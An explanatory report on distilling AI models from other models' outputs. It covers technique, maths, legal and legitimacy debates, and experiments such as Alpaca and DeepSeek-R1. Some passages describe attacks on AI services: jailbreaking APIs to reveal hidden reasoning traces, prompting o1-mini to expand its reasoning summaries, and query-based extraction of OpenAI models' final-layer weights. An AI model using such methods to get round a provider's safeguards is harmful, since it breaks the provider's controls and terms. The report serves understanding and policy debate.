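# Approximating AI models from their outputs: distillation, synthetic data, and the limits of law and legitimacy

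## What it means to learn from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The idea dates back to 2006, when, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classification model could learn from the labels a larger one produced and keep much of its knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google described the teacher-and-student version in 2015. For years after that, companies used distillation mainly to save money, by using a large, slow model to train a small, fast one.

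Distillation became a political subject when developers used it on models that belonged to others. A developer who cannot see inside a rival's model can still send it questions, collect the replies and train on them. Kobie (2026) reported in *What is AI distillation?* that by September 2026 the United States had accused many Chinese technology companies of doing this to American models. Arguments about such cases often fail to separate whether the copying works, whether any law forbids it and whether it is fair.

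### What goes into a language model and what comes out

Given a passage of text, a language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again. The model's abilities depend on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Toner (2026) estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of one of today's leading models fill a file of several terabytes. Helen Toner leads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

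Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little training in being useful. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that turn out well (reinforcement learning). The reward may be based on which of two answers people prefer, or on an automated check, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is correct.

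Pre-training uses mostly computing power. Post-training also uses skilled labour, because people have to write good answers and judge the model's attempts. A stronger model can do much of that work, and distillation is most often used at this stage. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development, but that the distiller still needs the rest of the training process.

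How much a would-be distiller can see depends on the provider. The developers of most frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, sell access through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to the model. Customers send text and receive text. They can't see the weights or the training data, and they usually can't see the full list of probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens.

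Many recent models also write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes the final answer. Techzine notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show customers the full trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) attributes such restrictions to companies wanting to stop others from distilling their models.

By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone may run the model under its licence and inspect every probability it computes and all the reasoning it writes out.

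### Six routes that leave the weights alone

Literally stealing a model means obtaining its weights. A capability can also spread in at least six other ways, which differ mainly in what the learner needs from the teacher.

**Training on the teacher's probabilities** is distillation in its original, technical sense. To complete the sentence "She poured herself a cup of", a teacher might give "tea" 60 per cent, "coffee" 35 per cent and "gravel" next to nothing. The finished sentence shows only the word that was picked, but a student trained on the whole list also learns that "coffee" was plausible and "gravel" was not. The method needs access to the teacher's internals, so, as Quanta Magazine pointed out, an outsider cannot use it covertly on a closed model. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that the student and teacher must also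 divide text into the same tokens, which is one reason the method works best within a single company's family of models. Google, for example, trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model of its own.

**Training on the teacher's written answers** requires much less. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, stores each one with its reply and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. A retailer that wants a cheap model to handle delivery queries could use its customers' old emails as prompts. Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, an early chat model, this way in 2023, using 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens of text, a small quantity by current standards. Training that uses only the teacher's text, without its weights or internal probabilities, is generally called output-based distillation, though technical papers such as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of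 Large Language Models* (2025) call it black-box distillation.

**Training on the teacher's reasoning traces** also uses the teacher's outputs, but here the text includes the working. In Mint's *Here's why AI model distillation has gained spotlight in AI race*, Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, said a reader learns far more from a maths book with detailed solutions than from one that prints only the final results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the traces of its R1 model to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Providers of closed models withhold the working. Lambert says some distillers write prompts designed to get round this restriction (jailbreaking), while others turn to open-weight teachers, where the full trace is available.

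**Using the teacher to grade** a student's attempts requires very little text from the teacher. The student drafts four replies to an angry customer, for example, the teacher marks each against a checklist (did it apologise, did it offer a refund), and reinforcement learning pushes the student towards the drafts that scored well. Much of the appeal is price. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and one from a model less than a cent. The student learns the teacher's standards but cannot imitate its phrasing, because it never sees the teacher's answers. This makes grading a borderline case of distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, includes it in the broad modern usage of the term, and Anthropic counts grading among the things its rivals extracted from its model, Claude.

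**Using the teacher to write synthetic data** goes beyond collecting its answers. Synthetic data is training data written by a model instead of people, whether or not the model belongs to a rival. The teacher may write the exercises as well as the solutions, or rewrite existing material in a cleaner form. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of automatically generated textbooks. This method overlaps heavily with training on answers, and in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that most of what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. A student that trains on a rival's answers is training on synthetic data, but a company can also produce synthetic data without taking anything from anyone else, by having its own older model write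 exercises for its new one.

**Learning from what others have published** requires no contact with the teacher. Research groups release large collections of model-written text and publish papers explaining how they trained their models. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset of reasoning examples, holds 1.2 million prompts and around 10 billion tokens. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* lists the open model Olmo 3 among those trained partly on this dataset. Olmo 3's developers could therefore use another model's worked solutions without querying that model themselves.

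With any of these methods, the student model keeps its own architecture and weights and learns selected behaviours, which may be many or few, so it does not become a replica.

### Where accusers and accused agree

Almost nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Toner called it "not inherently nefarious" and cited Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to give customers faster, cheaper models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which makes the strongest accusation on record, also describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models.

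Two of the companies that Anthropic has accused, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are just as open about using distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, covers both. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each subject and then distilled the experts into one model, DeepSeek-V4. Alibaba used large models to teach small ones for Qwen3, and reports that this took about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have taken. In both cases the teacher and student came from the same company.

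Companies also commonly train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, though the evidence for how common this is is thinner. Testifying in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Musk had an interest in making the practice look ordinary. A developer at the AI company Zyphra, who had less need of an excuse, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra also prefers models to human writers as a source of training data, because models are "vastly cheaper" and much of the quality survives. In October 2024, OpenAI published instructions for customers who wanted to distil its leading models through its API.

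The remaining dispute involves two complaints, one about whose model serves as the teacher and one about how the student's developer got access to it. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged the Chinese firms to be in breach of their terms of service because the firms meant to build competing products. On that view, a customer who paid full price under their own name to build a competing product would still be in the wrong. In its statement, Anthropic gives at least as much weight to the use of fraudulent accounts and to access from a country where it does not sell Claude. Sokhansanj, a critic of new restrictions, accepts much of the complaint about access but very little of the one about competition.

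Accusers use terms that imply wrongdoing, such as "illicit distillation" and "distillation attacks". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects that "attack" will taint a technique that universities and small companies depend on, though he agrees that some Chinese laboratories are jailbreaking APIs and that stopping them matters. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral term for distillation that the teacher's provider forbids, because it leaves open whether any court would enforce the ban.

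### Effective, lawful and legitimate

An approximation is effective if the student gains the capability itself, measured on tasks that were not used in its training. Testing on new tasks matters because a student can quite easily pick up a teacher's tone and layout without gaining its abilities. For example, a student that has not learned to do mathematics may set out a proof in the right style but get the theorem wrong.

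Learning from another model's outputs is lawful if it breaks no statute, contract or court order that applies to the person doing it, so its legality can depend on the person and the place. Someone who has accepted a provider's terms is bound by a contract, while someone who downloads the same text from a public archive may never have entered one. A breach of contract is also much less serious than a crime. Sokhansanj notes that an ordinary violation of terms of service does not generally fall under the main American law against computer intrusion.

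Learning from another model's outputs is legitimate if the person doing it can justify it to those it affects, whether or not the law allows it. Those affected include the teacher model's developer, the people whose writing trained the teacher, the student model's users, and anyone a badly safeguarded copy might harm. Toner observes that academics commonly distil commercial models and that most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers do not set out to compete. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether training on a model's outputs is theft or merely learning if nobody holds copyright in them.

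Suppose two developers both want a model that writes software. The first trains a student on the outputs of an open-weight teacher whose licence permits it, but collects too few examples. This approximation is lawful but ineffective, because the student writes neat code that fails on any new problem. The second agrees with a closed provider not to build a competing product, then breaks that contract by training a student on millions of the provider's answers. This student is an effective approximation that solves problems it has never seen.

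Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that had a legal way to learn from Kimi but was not allowed to use Claude in the same way. Sequoia is an investor with its own reasons to want looser rules, but the situation is odd whatever its motives. If Anthropic's accusation is right, some of what the Western laboratory lawfully learned from Kimi may have come from Claude, and it would be hard to say whether Moonshot or the Western laboratory should answer to Anthropic for that.

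## Why a model can be approximated from its answers

Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot concerns Claude's outputs alone, so it matters only if a model's abilities can be learned from its answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that people miss this possibility because they equate a model's knowledge with its parameters. They proposed treating it as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead. Anyone who can send inputs and read outputs can sample that mapping, and a second model with different weights can learn it from those samples.

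### What the wrong answers carry

A model that chooses among options first computes a raw score, or logit, for each one. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model will occasionally mistake for a garbage truck but almost never for a carrot. Suppose the teacher gives "BMW" a score of 5, "garbage truck" 3 and "carrot" 1. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives the probabilities.

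| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 1 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

A human label for the photograph is just "BMW". The teacher also assigns probabilities to the wrong answers, and it rates "garbage truck" about seven times as likely as "carrot", which shows that it treats a BMW as more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Thousands of such comparisons together describe how the teacher generalises, which is what the student's developer wants to copy.

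To copy it, the developer trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

If the developer also knows the correct labels $y$, the full distillation loss combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,H(y, q^{(1)}) + \lambda\,T^2\,H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)})$$

The superscripts give the temperature. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with only a small weight on the true labels. The factor $T^2$ is there because the teacher's influence on each training step shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises.

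A student that scores the BMW 5, the garbage truck 1 and the carrot 3 gives the right label a probability of 0.867, so its loss against the human label is 0.143, the same as the teacher's. The student's confusion between trucks and carrots shows up only in its loss against the teacher's probabilities. At $T=1$ the confusion raises that loss 0.203 above its minimum. At $T=2$ the increase is 0.155, which becomes 0.619 after applying the factor of 4. A higher temperature therefore gives the ranking of unlikely answers more weight in the student's training.

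Hinton and colleagues tested how much this extra information helps. They removed every image of the digit 3 from a student's training set of handwritten digits. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test set after the researchers tuned one bias term on that same test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3 per cent of the data reached 44.5 per cent accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0 per cent with the teacher's probabilities. Training on all the data gave 58.9 per cent. The teacher had seen the full dataset, so its probabilities conveyed much of the information in the data the student had not seen.

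### From probabilities to text

A language model also picks each token from a set of options, so the same loss applies at every position in a text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) showed, for machine translation, how a student can learn without the teacher's probabilities, which closed providers usually withhold.

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the student's probability for the same answer. Matching the two exactly means adding up a term for every possible answer, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. But the sum is also an average over the answers the teacher would actually write:

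$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which raises the probability that the student gives to each. The cross-entropy also splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p_\theta) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

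The entropy $H(q)$ measures how variable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student is from the teacher, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the BMW example at $T=1$, the teacher's entropy is 0.441 and the confused student's cross-entropy is 0.644, so the divergence is $0.644 - 0.441 = 0.203$. Because the entropy is constant, reducing the fine-tuning loss, averaged over the teacher's answers, reduces the divergence by the same amount. With unlimited samples, a developer who sees only text therefore has the same training target as one who sees every probability.

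Text is a noisy substitute for the teacher's probabilities because the number of samples is limited. If the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent, its share of a hundred samples would typically be within about five points of that, and an option with a probability of one in ten thousand might never appear. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) shows formally the advantage of seeing the full probabilities. When the student sees them, the paper's lower bound on the error is of the order of the number of distinct inputs divided by the number of examples. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model.

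But developers rarely need a hundred answers to one question, because they can ask many different questions and the student's shared weights pool what the answers have in common. Kim and Rush trained on only one answer per sentence, the most probable translation their search could find. On average, the teacher assigned that translation a probability of just 1.3 per cent for German and English, and 2.3 per cent for Thai and English. Even so, a much smaller student came close to the teacher's quality and ran ten times faster.

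### How small errors compound

A student trained to match the teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it has to continue from text that none of its training examples covered.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how mistakes accumulate when a learner imitates an expert over a series of steps. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the expert's path, it can make up to $k^2\varepsilon$ extra mistakes on average over $k$ steps. One mistake may spoil every later step, so a mistake at step 10 of 100 can lead to about 90 more. With $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the learner would make about five mistakes on average if each one ruined the rest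 of the task, and 0.1 if it always recovered at once.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and then has the expert show what it would have done in the situations the learner reached. The developer adds those corrections to the training data, retrains and repeats. The bound then falls to about $uk\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length $k$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own paths, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If even the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, $u$ grows with $k$ and interactive correction loses its advantage.

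The quadratic bound may be too pessimistic for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses copying with the logarithmic loss used in the equations above. Summed over a whole answer, this loss measures how probable the complete sequence is under the student model, so a low loss limits how far entire answers can drift from the expert's. The paper proves that the number of examples required need not grow with answer length, provided that the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range and the student can represent the expert. Under the same conditions, interactive correction brings no general improvement over plain copying.

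Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, argue that interactive methods still do better in practice because teachers are noisy. In their model, the teacher follows a perfect expert but, with probability $\eta$ at each step, does something else. To match the perfect expert from transcripts alone, a student needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-k}$ for answers of $k$ steps. With 1 per cent noise and answers of 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000, because only about one transcript in 23,000 is free of noise. A student that can query the noisy teacher about its own attempts needs a number that grows only polynomially with length. If a developer is content to reproduce the teacher, mistakes included, the more favourable setting of Foster and colleagues applies.

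On-policy distillation brings interactive correction to language models. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a version of it to close the gap between the text a student trains on and the text it later produces. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, by an AI company that sells training tools, describes a simple form. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how probable it finds each token, and each token $y_t$ earns a reward:

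$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning and hardly any to the final answer, which followed predictably from them, so the student learned where it had gone wrong.

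Raising the average of these rewards over the student's text reduces the KL divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$. This penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not, whereas plain copying penalizes it for failing to cover things the teacher would write. The student can therefore settle on one of the teacher's good approaches and ignore the rest.

This method is difficult for an outsider to use because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes an alternative that needs only text from the teacher. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the teacher's. The two models train together, so the feedback adapts as the student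 improves.

### When the teacher is too strong

A stronger teacher has more to pass on, but a small student may be unable to absorb it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula predicts the student's loss $L_S$, its cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better:

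$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the student's size, $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The middle factor grows when the teacher is much better than the student. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the penalty for failing to mimic it, and beyond a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula matched the observed losses to within about 1 per cent.

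Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation beats ordinary training. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training always catches up, and training a teacher for a single student is never worthwhile. Distillation is better when a teacher already exists and the student's budget is modest. A developer who learns from a rival's model is in that position, because the rival has paid for the teacher. The comparison is loose, because the students in the study saw the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, whereas most outsiders fine-tune on text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the formula does not carry over directly to on-policy training, where the text the student learns from changes as the student improves.

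In Busbridge and colleagues' data, a teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Later work found that the match between teacher and student also matters. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, paired one student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised its average accuracy on other tasks by 4.3 per cent over ordinary pre-training, while the largest, at 8 billion parameters, raised it by 2.8 per cent. Some teachers that were smaller and less trained than the student still helped a little. The differences are small and the accuracy measures are noisy, so the results are better evidence that the gains from stronger teachers level off than that strong teachers do harm.

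Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted a comparable law to on-policy distillation, using Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and mathematics problems. If $G$ is the student's best accuracy, $G_T$ the teacher's accuracy, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ their sizes in billions of parameters, then approximately

$$1-G = 0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

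When the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size and the score of a teacher of that size, because increasing the teacher's size stopped helping at about that point. The student's remaining errors are nearly proportional to the teacher's, and a larger student removes more of the teacher's errors. In every pair where the teacher was smaller, the student outperformed it. The smallest student scored 40.8 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one.

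The positive exponent on $N_T$ means that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one produces the better student. Bao and colleagues tested this by stopping a 3-billion-parameter teacher partway through its training, when it scored 66.0 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 73.8 per cent after learning from this teacher, and 77.5 per cent after learning from a fully trained teacher that was half the first teacher's size and scored 63.6 per cent. A teacher's test score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its student will do.

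The same experiments show how much a student loses by training on the teacher's text instead of having the teacher score the student's own text. The loss was under one point when both started from the same base model. It rose to 28.4 points when a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher taught a 14-billion-parameter student, because imitating the weak teacher reduced the student's performance to the teacher's level. The comparison did not include teachers larger than the student, though copying a frontier model usually involves one.

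### Skills the prompts never reach

Each of these losses is an average over a set of prompts, so it constrains the student only on those prompts and similar ones. A developer who collects a million answers about Python learns little about how the teacher answers chemistry questions. Hinton and colleagues found a partial exception when they trained a student only on images of 7s and 8s. It misread 47.3 per cent of all test digits, and 13.2 per cent after they adjusted two bias terms. But the student learned about the other digits from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them, and answers naming only 7s and 8s would have contained almost nothing about those digits.

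The student's earlier training matters for the same reason. A student with broad pre-training may need only a few examples to start using an ability it has partly learned. If a fact was missing from its training, having the teacher score the student's own attempts helps little, because the student will never produce the right words for the teacher to reward. Thinking Machines Lab faced this problem when it built an assistant that needed knowledge of the company's internal documents. It first trained the model on text containing the new knowledge, then used on-policy distillation to restore the behaviour that this training had damaged.

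### Why copying costs less than discovery

Reinforcement learning can teach a model only if at least one attempt succeeds. If a problem requires ten correct decisions and the model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. A worked solution shows all ten, and fine-tuning on it can raise the probability of each directly.

Reinforcement learning does stall on hard problems in this way. In *BREAD* (2025), a base model attempted each of 256 problems eight times and failed every attempt on nearly half of them. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), if a model takes some necessary step with probability $p$, that step is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is zero, there is nothing to reinforce, however long training continues. *POPE* (2026) avoids this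 by giving the model guidance from a human-written solution while it practises.

Even when some attempts succeed, checking only final answers gives a student little information. A student that answers 21 when the answer is something else learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it chose the wrong operation or made an arithmetic error. Reasoning traces supply this missing information. *CoT Information* (2025) uses the question "Which is larger, 8.9 or 8.10?" A student that sees only the answer, 8.9, might learn the false rule that the number with fewer digits is always larger. The written working rules that out immediately because it compares the tenths. A false rule that gives the wrong final answer on 1 per cent of questions takes about a hundred answers to expose, but its working may look wrong every time. Hiding the trace therefore hinders a distiller more than the amount of missing text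 would suggest.

On-policy distillation gave Alibaba better results on Qwen3 than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the chip time (1,800 hours instead of 17,920). In the company's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, a student that had already copied a teacher's answers scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6 per cent, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent. The 1,800 hours exclude the work of making the teacher, which a copier avoids.

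A worked solution helps a student model only if the model can follow it. *BREAD* describes a simplified case in which the expert takes larger steps than the student can represent. The student then learns nothing from copying the expert's solution and never earns a reward in the reinforcement learning that follows. To avoid this, the method starts the student near the end of the expert's solution and moves the starting point back as the student succeeds.

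### Extracting the parameters themselves

Some attacks use a model's answers to calculate its parameters, and press accounts sometimes confuse them with distillation. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated such attacks on machine-learning services from BigML and Amazon. For a simple yes-or-no model with a logistic output, the reported confidence $c$ satisfies $\log\frac{c}{1-c} = w\cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the input and the weights $w$ and bias $b$ are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so 101 suitable queries determine the 101 unknowns of a model with 100 inputs. The paper used a different method for decision trees. Without the confidence scores, an attacker had to train a substitute on the labels, which worked less well.

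This approach does not scale to a whole language model, which has many layers and billions of parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer, which multiplies an internal vector of $d$ numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Although each list of scores has far more than $d$ entries, all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of $d$ dimensions. Given enough responses, one can use standard linear algebra to find $d$ and then the matrix.

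Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, and learned that the models' internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the vector size of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the basic attack recovers a matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates, and that a refinement narrows this to a rotation or reflection.

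Recovering a model's final matrix does not give an attacker the model's abilities. The matrix converts the internal vector into scores, but the layers that compute that vector remain hidden. Someone who has babbage's matrix cannot use it to answer new prompts, whereas a distilled student can answer them even if its developer knows none of the teacher's parameters.

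## Experiments that train one model on another's answers

Since 2023 researchers have measured how much a student model gains from a teacher's answers by testing it before and after fine-tuning on them. A higher score alone does not show that the student learned a new ability from the teacher. It may instead have learned a style that graders prefer, seen the test questions before, or already had the ability and needed only a little training to use it.

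### Cheap copies of ChatGPT

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Alpaca, an early Stanford chat model, for less than 600 dollars. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then gave these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and prompted it for more. This produced 52,000 training pairs for under 500 dollars. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on those pairs took three hours on eight chips and cost under 100 dollars. The total excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on text-davinci-003.

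Five of the students who built Alpaca then compared its answers with the teacher's, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher won 89. The result surprised the team, who warned that their test was small and narrow. It covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. Alpaca did worse on facts. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

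Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether student models like Alpaca had learned anything beyond good presentation. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. They could gather this broad collection without querying ChatGPT because users had already posted so much of its output: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

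In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends. But training on the broad collection did not improve scores on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent before this training and 15 per cent after it, compared with 31 per cent for ChatGPT.

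A second dataset worked much better. The team took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Training on these raised the same model's score from 20 to 27 per cent, which closed most of the gap to ChatGPT. Learning 6,000 facts can hardly explain such a rise on questions about other things, so part of the gain probably came from practice in giving the short answers that score well on the test.

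Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the students copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13 per cent of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time, so the imitation was almost perfect on this measure. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but got everything wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise would easily miss the errors.

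The team concluded that pre-training supplies most of a model's ability and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to draw on it. A larger base model improved the scores far more than extra ChatGPT text did. They cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap, and that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and plain supervised training.

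### What reasoning traces changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length, but showed customers only a summary of its reasoning. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked around this in *O1 Replication Journey*. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), they prompted o1-mini, a smaller model in the series, to expand its summaries into full reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model already strong in mathematics, on tens of thousands of the resulting solutions.

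The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for gifted school pupils. The larger o1-preview solved 12, and the paper's title claims that the student surpassed it. One problem is a very small margin, and o1-preview was the wrong model to compare with. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21.

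DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it didn't have to reconstruct any hidden reasoning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1. They did no reinforcement learning afterwards, though they expected it would have raised the scores substantially. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

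The most informative part of the report compares models of the same size. DeepSeek trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the 32-billion-parameter distilled student as a Qwen2.5 model too, so the two differ mainly in how they learned to reason. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

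| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did best on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from a strong teacher than from their own trial and error, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

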